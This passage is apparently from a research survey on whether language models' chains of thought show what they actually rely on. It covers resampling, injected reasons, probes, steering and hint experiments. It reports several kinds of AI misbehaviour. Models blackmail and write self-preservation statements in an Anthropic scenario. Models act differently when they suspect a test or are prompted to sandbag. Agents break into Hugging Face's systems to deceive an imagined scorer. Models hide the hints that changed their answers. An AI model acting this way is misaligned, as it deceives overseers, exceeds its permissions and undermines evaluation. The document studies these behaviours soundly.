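| I should order the test. | A conclusion | It stops |

The model presents the first three propositions as settled. The word "about" makes little difference, since any figure below one in three would count against the test at the stated costs. A reader should check whether the doctor's message supplied the costs before attributing the third sentence to the model.

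The third step is harder to interpret because its conclusion doesn't follow from the figures. A reader can list premises that would make it follow, such as a higher chance of disease, but the model may have made an error in reasoning without relying on any extra premise. The text alone doesn't show which happened, or whether the model used the 20% at all.

### Changing a sentence and running the rest again

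To test whether a sentence affects the model's conclusion, researchers can remove it, negate it or insert a new one, then let the model continue. Tokens are sampled partly at random, so a single continuation is weak evidence. Researchers generate many and compare how often the model reaches each conclusion. This method is called resampling.

Bogdan and colleagues do this for each sentence in turn. They generate 100 continuations that keep the sentence and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes something else in its place. They exclude replacements that mean much the same as the original. Then they compare the two sets of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when each answer appears in the same proportion in both sets and grows as the proportions differ more.

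Suppose the kidney model orders the test in 90% of continuations that keep "20%" and in 40% of those that replace it. The divergence is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. If the model still orders the test in 88% of continuations after the replacement, the divergence is about 0.002, and the sentence has almost no effect on whether the model orders the test.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each, with an average length of 144 sentences. Sentences that stated a plan, expressed doubt or retracted an earlier step influenced the final answer more than sentences that recalled a fact or carried out a calculation.

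The facts and calculations may still have affected the answer. When the researchers instead used forced answers, cutting off the reasoning after each sentence and making the model answer immediately, the calculations had the largest effect. Once a model has a plan, it may be almost certain to carry out the calculation, so deleting one version leads it to write another. A low score under resampling can therefore mean either that the model didn't need the proposition or that it would have reached it anyway.

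In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by resampling until a sentence's content no longer appears anywhere in the rest of the text. They call the number of attempts this takes the sentence's resilience. They then measure how much the content's absence changes the outcome.

They tried this on a scenario from a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model can blackmail someone by threatening to expose his affair. Four reasoning models each produced 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. Some contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which most readers would take to be the main premise. But sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and the outcomes without them diverged by only about 0.001 to 0.003, roughly as little as the change from 90% to 88% in the kidney example.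 Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect on the outcome.

Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival work more like rationalisations than causes. This is good evidence that those statements had almost no effect as premises. It is weaker evidence about the models' goals, since a tendency towards self-preservation could have shaped the plan without the model writing it down.

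The same researchers found that the wording of an edit matters. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as a doubt or an ethical objection. Handwritten sentences usually had little effect. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had larger effects, and sometimes eliminated blackmail. Models tended to ignore or quickly override text that didn't fit what they had been writing. So if pasting a sentence into a chain of thought changes nothing, the model might still have acted on the same proposition had it written the sentence itself.

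### Injecting a reason

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a method called Thought Injection to insert reasons that the models would be unlikely to produce. They used 50 requests for lists with one almost inevitable item, such as Albert Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They put a reason for leaving the item out into the model's reasoning, and the model continued as if it had written the reason itself. The "extreme" reason for leaving out Einstein is that he is human and the model hates humans, while the "plausible" one is that pseudoscientific groups have misused his name.

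Three open-weight models answered every request 100 times without an injected reason and 100 times with each kind of injected reason, for 45,000 answers in all. The researchers then asked the models why they hadn't mentioned the item, and counted how often the models acknowledged the injected reason.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the expected item, nothing injected | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
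| Lists with it after an extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Lists with it after a plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Acknowledged the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Acknowledged the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The text in the chain of thought clearly controlled the answer, but it is less clear that the models acted on the reason they were given. Each injection contained a decision, such as "I should avoid Einstein", as well as a reason, and the models may have followed the decision and ignored the reason. The results give this reading some support, because Qwen3-235B left the item out about as often for an absurd reason as for a respectable one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so more often for the absurd reason. Researchers could test this by injecting the claim about pseudoscience without the decision and checking whether the models still leave Einstein out.

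This also helps explain why handwritten text had such a large effect here and so little in the blackmail scenario. An explicit decision about a list is easy to follow, and the model has no strong reason to reconsider it. When a sentence of doubt appears in the middle of a developing plan, all the surrounding text also influences what the model does next.

The follow-up answers bear on whether one can ask a model for its premises instead of reading its reasoning. Models often invented a different explanation, for example that they had wanted a variety of scientific fields. The percentages may somewhat understate how often models acknowledged the real reason for an omission, because Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up answers, one for every injected sample, and in some of those samples the item was still on the list. Even so, Qwen3-8B left the item out more than 90% of the time after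 an extreme reason and acknowledged that reason in only 1% of its answers.

A model can also treat a proposition as settled when its own input contradicts it. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an experiment that gave six reasoning models a false belief about what a user had asked for. A model asked for a haiku on one topic would take the request to be about another, such as quarks or antibiotics. The intervention changed how all six models quoted the request. A reader who saw only the chain of thought would have no reason to doubt the model's account of its task, but anyone who compared it with the user's message would see the mistake.

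### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Resampling is a slow way to find the important sentences in a chain of thought, but Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* that finding them by careful reading is difficult. They took chains of thought from five open-weight models that had solved mathematics problems correctly, and deleted one step after another. They restored a step if the model could no longer give the right answer in at least four out of five attempts, or if the shortened text became too unlike what the model would naturally write.

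The order of deletion affected how many steps remained. When the researchers chose the order by calculating each step's influence inside the model, 18% to 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and the problems. When another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the order by reading the text, 31% to 43% remained. Deleting steps in random order left 22% to 33%, so Gemini's order was worse than a random one.

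Nikankin and colleagues then trained probes to predict from a step's activations whether the step was important or removable. Without using the text that came after the step, the probes were right at least 80% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. Gemini was right at most 60% of the time. Some of the propositions that a reader lists from a long chain of thought are therefore probably dispensable, however prominent they look.

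The probes are less useful for finding out what one particular model relied on. Their training labels came from the method based on internal influence, which favours the probes, although the researchers also ran a check with other labels. A step can be removable simply because a later one repeats it. Probes trained on one model's activations could also predict the important steps in another model's reasoning about equally well. The probes may therefore be detecting which steps the argument needs, which any model processing the text could work out, rather than a private record of what the first model used.

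### "This is probably a test"

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being watched, a good test result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Sentences such as "this is probably a test" are therefore among the most closely studied statements in chains of thought.

The UK's AI Security Institute looked for mentions of testing in the reasoning of models it had placed in simulated research tasks inside an AI company. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that a model that mentions testing isn't necessarily reasoning as if the scenario is a test. Models often raised the possibility, carried on with the task, and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. Under the second step of the reading procedure, those models treated it as settled that the situation was real.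 Counting mentions alone would lead to the opposite conclusion. The Institute counted no mentions for GPT-5, but this is uninformative because it couldn't read that model's reasoning.

According to *Literature Review*, a set of reader's notes on Anthropic's blackmail experiment, models resorted to blackmail far more often when their chain of thought indicated that the situation was real than when it indicated a test. The obvious explanation is that believing they were being tested made the models behave better.

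But the experimenters only sorted the chains of thought by what the models had written, so the difference is a correlation. A model already inclined to refuse might have mentioned a test as one more reason, and a model that had settled on blackmail might have called the situation real to justify it. Or a model that examined the scenario more carefully might have noticed both that it looked staged and that blackmail was wrong. The scenario did give models some reason to think it was staged. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that they forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer more options.

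*Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers in a task called Donation Bet. When the researchers added a note to the prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation, nearly all the models mentioned testing more often and showed much less bias. Without the note, answers whose reasoning mentioned testing were only somewhat less biased than the others. So information about being tested can change behaviour, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a model's own sentence about testing. The note was in the prompt, and being told that their behaviour was under examination might make models careful whatever they believed.

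*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used prompts designed to make models underperform on purpose. The researchers collected 2,419 cases in which a model answered wrongly with such a prompt and correctly with an ordinary one, then replaced the reasoning from the wrong answer with the reasoning from the correct one. In 2,402 cases (99.3%), the original reasoning mentioned the evaluation or a plan to underperform, and the replacement restored the correct answer.

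This shows that the answers depended on the text, but not specifically on the statements about testing. The researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with one from a successful attempt at the same question, which probably contained the solution. They also counted a broad list of words as mentions, including "threshold" and "incorrect answer". A more specific test would remove only the claim about being tested and resample until it stayed out, as Macar and colleagues did with the statements about survival.

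### Awareness that a model doesn't write down

A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this in six open-weight models. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, telling the model in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then used the probe to separate real conversations from questions in standard tests.

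The probe's score is how often it would rank a random conversation as more like ordinary use than a random test question, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Yet when the models answered 1,000 test questions three times each, a judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of the responses. How test-like the probe rated a prompt also didn't reliably predict whether a model mentioned a test, and the correlation between the two was below 0.19 in all six models.

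That low correlation is slightly less striking than it looks, because nearly all the responses scored zero and even a perfect probe would have correlated well below 1. But in most of the models, a probe pointing in a random direction did about as well, so there is little sign of a close link between the probe's readings and the scores. The researchers also pushed the activations of four models towards the "evaluator" side, and three of them then mentioned testing more often, as expected. The internal direction can therefore influence what a model writes, though it seldom leads to a statement on its own.

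A probe that distinguishes test questions from ordinary conversations may detect only their difference in format, so its success isn't enough to conclude that these models silently believed they were being tested. When *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) varied format and context separately, the best open model scored only 0.622 on the same scale. A detector for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than chance. To show that a model relies on an unwritten belief about testing, researchers would have to change the internal state and find that the model handles the task itself differently, beyond talking more about tests.

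Developers face the same uncertainty with their most advanced models. Heidari and colleagues point to reports of evaluation awareness from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They cite a 2026 Anthropic document reporting that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. Training a model not to mention tests would remove that warning sign, but the model might still recognise tests.

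### What the Hugging Face agents took for granted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers read roughly 1,300 records of the agents' work, including the raw chains of thought. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They investigated what the agents were trying to achieve and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

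Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they had already found a way to produce the answers by cheating. But after reading a paper about the benchmark, they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this scorer. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks.

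An observer who saw only the agents' actions, and assumed that the agents knew how the scoring worked, would have to conclude that they wanted something other than a high score. The chains of thought suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the agents treated the existence of the imagined check as settled. They planned around it, warned one another about it and took risks to get past it. They were less certain about the details. One agent asked a question and immediately answered it: "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged? Yes transcript".

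METR infers from this reasoning that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the scorer rather than to steal the answers. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help other agents. A supervisor searching the text would have found signs that the agents knew they were breaking the rules, but knowing this didn't stop the agents.

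The agents' behaviour gives METR's inference some independent support. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they would have had little use for legitimate solutions, and their interest in the attack fell when it revealed nothing about the scorer. But many agents also stopped running at about that time, which would have reduced activity anyway. Some agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the ones running their own tasks, and METR couldn't establish why they thought so.

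METR acknowledges limits on how well it could check its evidence. The records were so long that the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although about 5% of the agents ran on that same model. They caught it making mistakes and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents' motives look better than they were. The researchers also couldn't run the internal OpenAI model behind the other 95% or so of the agents, so they couldn't remove the belief about the scorer from its reasoning and see whether it would still have joined the attack.

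## Is the answer fixed before the reasoning is written?

The kidney model wrote "20%" and then ordered a test that this figure doesn't support. It may have made a mistake in the last step. Or it may have chosen the test before writing anything and then produced the kind of text that usually precedes such a choice, in which case the 20% would have had no effect on the decision. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities by examining models partway through their reasoning to see whether the answer is already present.

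### Three readings of an unfinished chain of thought

The simplest method is to make the model answer before it finishes reasoning. If it gives the same answer after two sentences as after fifty, the last forty-eight apparently didn't affect the answer. The method dates back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which investigated whether models' stated reasoning explains their answers.

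Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared forced answers with two other ways of predicting the model's final answer from a partial chain of thought. The first was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and combines their activations, whereas an ordinary probe reads the activations at a single token. The researchers trained it on chains of thought cut off at random points to predict the answer the model eventually gave. The second was a text monitor, a separate language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that was given only the question and the partial text and predicted which answer the first model would choose. The researchers told it not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning.

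Suppose the kidney model has written only "Her results are mostly normal." A monitor would probably output "N/A". If a probe and a forced answer both pointed to ordering the test, they would reveal something that wasn't yet in the text. But forcing an answer gives the model a little more computation, which it may use to work out an answer it didn't already have. A probe doesn't affect the model's computation, but it will pick up anything that predicts the final answer, whether or not the model uses it.

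### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which tend to need several steps. On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers matched the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

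The researchers call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing this. To measure it, they compare how quickly the probe and the monitor become more accurate as the text gets longer. The difference between the two rates is large when the probe is accurate from the start and the monitor improves steeply, and close to 0 when both improve at the same rate.

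| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is sharp for DeepSeek-R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS, whose figure for hard questions is still about half its figure for easy ones. The measure has two limitations. It would be 0 if the probe stayed equally far ahead of the monitor throughout, even though the text would be lagging the whole time. And because the monitor was told to be cautious, it will lag on any text that gives reasons before a conclusion, even if the text is an honest account of the reasoning.

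DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was more misleading when it answered a multiple-choice question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted option B with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. Someone who read only the text would conclude that the model was still undecided.

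Larger models reached their answers earlier in the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained to imitate its written reasoning. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The gap between probe and monitor was also narrower in the smaller models, especially early in the reasoning. A larger model may recall an answer that a smaller one has to work out, so on a fixed set of questions the text may become less informative as models improve. However, the smaller models also had a different kind of training, so size may not be the whole explanation.

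### What backtracking shows

Boppana and colleagues found that models write "wait" or "let me reconsider" less often when they are confident. They had the monitor label every step in which a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 answers on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These answers had 2 labelled steps per 100, compared with 4.5 in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. If the models wrote most of their reasoning for show, each model's two rates should be about the same.

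Expressions of doubt therefore carry some information about the model's internal state. But they were still about half as common in the confident answers, so these figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that such expressions occur "almost exclusively" in answers where the probe's reading shifts a lot.

The researchers also checked whether expressions of doubt appeared close to changes in the probe's reading. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often just after a change, but this wasn't true on GPQA-Diamond. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers defined "close" and "change". A reader therefore can't assume that "wait" marks the moment when a model changed its mind.

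### Steering an answer that is already there

Researchers have to change an early answer to find out whether it plays any part in the decision. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* with five small instruction-tuned models, which can write out reasoning when prompted but are not specially trained to do so. The models answered yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, sport, socially acceptable behaviour and simple logic.

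For each model and task, the researchers recorded the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. They averaged these over the questions to which the model eventually answered yes, did the same for no, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the space of activations. Whether a new question's activations lay more towards the "yes" or "no" end of this direction predicted the final answer with a score above 0.9 in most cases, where 0.5 is chance. The score was lower on the logic questions, at 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on those questions, as one would expect if the models worked out those answers as they wrote.

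Cox and colleagues then took questions the models had answered correctly and pushed the activations towards the opposite answer as the models wrote. This flipped the answer in more than half of cases. Pushes of the same size in random directions consistently had less effect, particularly in the two largest models. This comparison matters because a push strong enough to make a model guess at random would flip half of its yes-or-no answers.

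When an answer flipped, the text had to get from the question to the wrong answer somehow. GPT-5-mini sorted these texts by whether they contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed. Two of the outcomes matter most for reading beliefs from premises:

- In **confabulation**, the model invents a false premise and the conclusion follows from it. One question stated that Mel had finished above Ada in a golf tournament and Mya below her, and asked whether Ada could have finished first. The steered model wrote that Ada had finished above Mel and therefore above both.
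- In **non-entailment**, the premises are true and the conclusion doesn't follow. One question stated that limes were the cheapest of three fruits. The steered model repeated this and then answered that it was implausible for limes to be the cheapest.

Both methods of attributing beliefs go wrong when a model confabulates. Someone who reads the premises will say the model believes that Ada beat Mel. So will someone who sees only the answer and assumes that the model is rational. Their agreement doesn't show that they are right, because the pressure towards the answer came first and the model made the premise fit. A reader can find the mistake only by comparing the text with the question. It is also unclear whether the model relied on the false premise. The pressure may have made it treat the premise as true, and the premise, once written, became input to the next line.

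When the premises don't entail the answer, reading the premises gives a better result. The text correctly reports that limes were the cheapest, a fact the model had been given, whereas an observer who reasoned back from the answer would attribute to the model the absurd belief that they were not. But the reader would still be wrong to think that this fact had produced the answer. The kidney text also has a premise that doesn't support the decision. In such cases, a reader can't tell from the text whether the model made a faulty inference from the premises or reached its answer without using them.

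In a random sample of 200 sorted texts, 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, while 47 were confabulations and 40 were non-entailments. Texts with both faults became relatively more common as the steering grew stronger, so in many cases the steering may simply have damaged the model's reasoning. GPT-5-mini, which sorted the texts, gave the same label on a second attempt only 81.5% of the time.

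Cox and colleagues argue that when the final answer does not follow from the written reasoning (non-entailment), the model has reached it by a route that bypasses the text. However, they steered every token the model wrote, including the answer. Their result shows that steering can make a model bypass the text, but not that models do so without steering. They also tried the method on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. Its answer was harder to predict in advance on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even on that task. They speculate that reasoning models depend more on what they write.

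Decisions to act may be different. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that before a reasoning model had written a single token of reasoning, a probe could in some cases predict whether it would call an outside tool. Steering flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision instead of opposing it. Ordering a kidney test is more like calling a tool than like answering a logic question. But the results vary so widely that nobody could say how a particular model would behave without testing it.

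### Following the answer step by step

On some kinds of question, written reasoning seldom improves the answer much. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) mainly used such questions in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, including tests of common sense and law-school admission problems. They recorded each model's answer before it wrote any reasoning, then tracked the probability it gave to its final answer after each reasoning step.

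Distilled models changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. When the models trained by reinforcement learning changed an answer, they were more likely than the instruction-tuned models to be correcting a mistake. The distilled models' confidence often rose sharply near the end of the reasoning, whereas Qwen3-32B, one of the reasoning models, was usually about as confident at the beginning as at the end.

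The 65% may be too high. Boppana and colleagues found that in small distilled models, probes predicted the final answer much better than forced answers did, perhaps because stopping the reasoning abruptly puts such a model in an unfamiliar situation. Lewis-Lim's study used two of the same distilled models, so some of the apparent changes of mind may be bad forced answers from models that already had some of the relevant information.

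Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added misleading cues to the questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a randomly chosen option. When the cue changed the answer, confidence in the cued answer rose during the reasoning in some distilled models, even when the text never mentioned the cue's influence. In the reasoning models, confidence was high from the start, even when the text did mention it. A chain of thought can therefore help produce an answer while leaving out the reason for it, or give the right reason after the answer is settled. Tests that change the text and look for a change in the answer can't detect either problem.

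To track a model's beliefs more closely, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, interrupted models partway through logic problems and asked how confident they were. They hoped to separate the steps that influenced the answer from those that only sounded plausible. However, a model's reported confidence may be inaccurate.

*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* used probes to test whether Gemma-3 27B settles on an answer early in its reasoning, and found almost no sign that it does. The model answered 500 two-option questions with about 260 tokens of reasoning each. Probes that read one token at a time stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens, and matched the model's own accuracy only in the last 10. The post concludes that models probably use the text as a scratchpad and work out the answer very late.

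This null result may be due more to the probes than to the model. Boppana and colleagues' single-token probes on DeepSeek-R1 were right only 32% of the time, when chance was about 28%. Their attention probes on the same model were right 88% of the time. An attention probe they trained on random labels stayed at chance, so the successful probes weren't just learning to answer the questions themselves. Information about the answer seems to be spread across many tokens, so single-token probes will mostly miss it.

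### Is an early answer a belief?

A model that is forced to answer may only be guessing. If it is 40% confident of one option and 20% confident of each of the others, it will choose the first. A probe that confidently predicts this choice doesn't show that the model has settled on an answer, because the probe's confidence about what the model will answer is different from the model's confidence that the answer is true. Similarly, before a regular customer has decided what to order, a waiter may be 90% sure that she will choose the fish, and he may be right nine times out of ten.

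An early answer can also change. One question asked DeepSeek-R1 for the output of a line of Python code. The probe's confidence in option B rose to 90% as the model went through the choices using the rules of Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's reading changed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between the answer a probe can read and the answer a model would give. When the researchers asked directly for the answer at successive points in the reasoning, the model usually settled on the correct one only near the end.

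A probe may also detect only the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles in which a model chooses among several named candidates. They looked at the activations just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted the name that came next with 97% accuracy, compared with 23% for guessing. Another probe, trained on the same activations to predict the final answer, was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing.

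This is a serious problem for probes that succeed only just before the model states its answer, but less so for the results on easy questions. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning turned on, on questions from the MMLU test, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate mentioned. This experiment resembles Boppana's more closely than the puzzle experiment does. But it differed from the puzzle experiment in model, task and type of probe, so nobody knows which difference explains the different results.

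In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of each answer through the reasoning of several model families to locate the point where a model settles on one. They found that passing guesses typically gave way to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. The text after that point did not change the answer's probability. If this is right, the model is more likely to have relied on premises that appear before that point than on those that appear after it.

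### Could the text still have changed the answer?

A model that has its answer early could still use its written reasoning as a check. Suppose a nurse is sure of a dose but checks the label anyway, and the label matches. Her confidence hasn't changed, but the check was still useful because she would have changed the dose if the label had listed a different one.

Cox and colleagues took questions about anachronisms that five models had answered correctly and replaced the written reasoning with dots. The models changed only 2% to 14% of their answers, so they usually didn't need the text to reach the same answer. The researchers then had GPT-5 edit the reasoning as little as possible to make it support the opposite answer, and the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers. The same kind of edit changed only 10% to 38% of answers to questions about acceptable behaviour, so the models relied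 on the text much less for those questions.

Cox and colleagues take these results as evidence that the answers depend little on the written reasoning. The anachronism results fit better with the idea that models have an answer before they write their reasoning, but will abandon it if the reasoning supports a different one.

 

When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, the model used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of its accuracy, so most of the text was unnecessary for most questions. Some of the lost accuracy may come from cases like the Python question, where a late step corrects a confident mistake.

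On harder problems, the written steps seem to help determine the answer rather than only check one already chosen. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) forced an answer after each step and found that fewer than 5% of the attempts that ended correctly had the correct answer after the first step. DeepSeek-R1's results on GPQA-Diamond and the weak performance of early probes on logic questions also suggest this.

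A model may believe the premises it writes even if it settled on its answer before writing them. A teacher who knows by heart that 12 × 12 is 144 may write out 120 + 24 for a pupil. She believes the sum is correct, but she didn't use it to reach the answer. An early answer is therefore evidence that the text doesn't record how the model decided, but weaker evidence that the text doesn't state what the model believes.

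### Does the reasoning happen in the text at all?

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues more generally for a default working hypothesis that models reason mainly through changing internal states, which the written text only partly shows. Wang compares this with two other explanations of why models do better when they reason at length: the reasoning happens mainly in the written text, or the model benefits from more computation of any kind.

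Wang argues that the other two explanations leave too much out. If models reasoned mainly through the text, it would be hard to explain why the text so often omits what influenced the answer, or why probes can find answers before they appear in the text. If only the amount of computation mattered, it would be hard to explain why changing a few specific internal features can improve a model's reasoning without any written steps. Wang accepts that the text can matter more when a task requires a model to write down intermediate results or pass them to a tool. He also says that some evidence would count against his view, such as repeated findings that changes to the text affect answers more than comparable changes to internal states, with the amount of computation held equal.

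Some of the evidence already suggests that the content of the written reasoning affects the answer. When GPT-5 edited the models' reasoning about anachronisms, many answers changed. The edits were meant to be minimal, so the models had roughly as much text to process as before, and extra computation can't easily explain the changes. In GPT-OSS 20B, pushing the internal state towards another answer did almost nothing, although a better steering method might have worked. The tool-calling results favour Wang's view, because the internal state predicted the decision before any text existed, and changing that state often changed the decision.

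The contrast between text and internal states is also less sharp than Wang's title implies. A written premise, like the remainder 147 in Claude's search for a common divisor, can both report something the model has already computed and affect what it computes next. For the kidney model, researchers could force an answer before the first sentence and then, in a separate run, change "20%" to "2%". If the model orders the test both times, the figure probably had little effect on the decision. If it orders the test at the start but not after reading "2%", it had an answer early but still relied on the figure to confirm it.

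## Do models act on premises they do not write down?

Suppose the doctor's message to the kidney model ended with a remark that a senior colleague would order the test. The model writes its four sentences, never mentions the colleague, and orders the test. If it would have decided against the test without the remark, someone who read only the chain of thought couldn't tell that the remark changed the decision. The remark's influence would also explain why the decision doesn't follow from the 20%.

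No text can state everything a reasoner relies on, so an omission alone proves little. Researchers therefore add a piece of information to the prompt, then check whether it changes the answer and whether the model mentions it in its chain of thought.

### Planting a hint

The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that favours a different option.
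3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the hint.

If a model switches its answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and acknowledges the hint in 80 of those 200, its rate is 40%. The rate excludes the other 800 questions.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of putting a bias into a prompt, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers, and checking whether the model mentions it. Models followed the biases without mentioning them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

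*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 answers. With the five hints that added text to the prompt, models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Young measured acknowledgement of the hint in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the written reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched the text for phrases that indicated acknowledgement and sent it to a panel of three models only if it found none.

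| What the hint told the model | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
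| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two figures for the professor are far apart because a model can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Sonnet judged that they often gave a different reason for their answer. In those cases, the model writes down that a professor favours B and omits only the effect this had on its answer.

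By Sonnet's count, the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of it. Young also searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers, but a short final answer may give no reasons for any of its claims. Either way, reading the chain of thought reveals many more of the hints.

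### How much do the rates depend on the researcher?

Three studies reported very different rates at which DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence. Chen and colleagues found 39%, and Young found 74.8%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, which may have made them easier to notice and mention.

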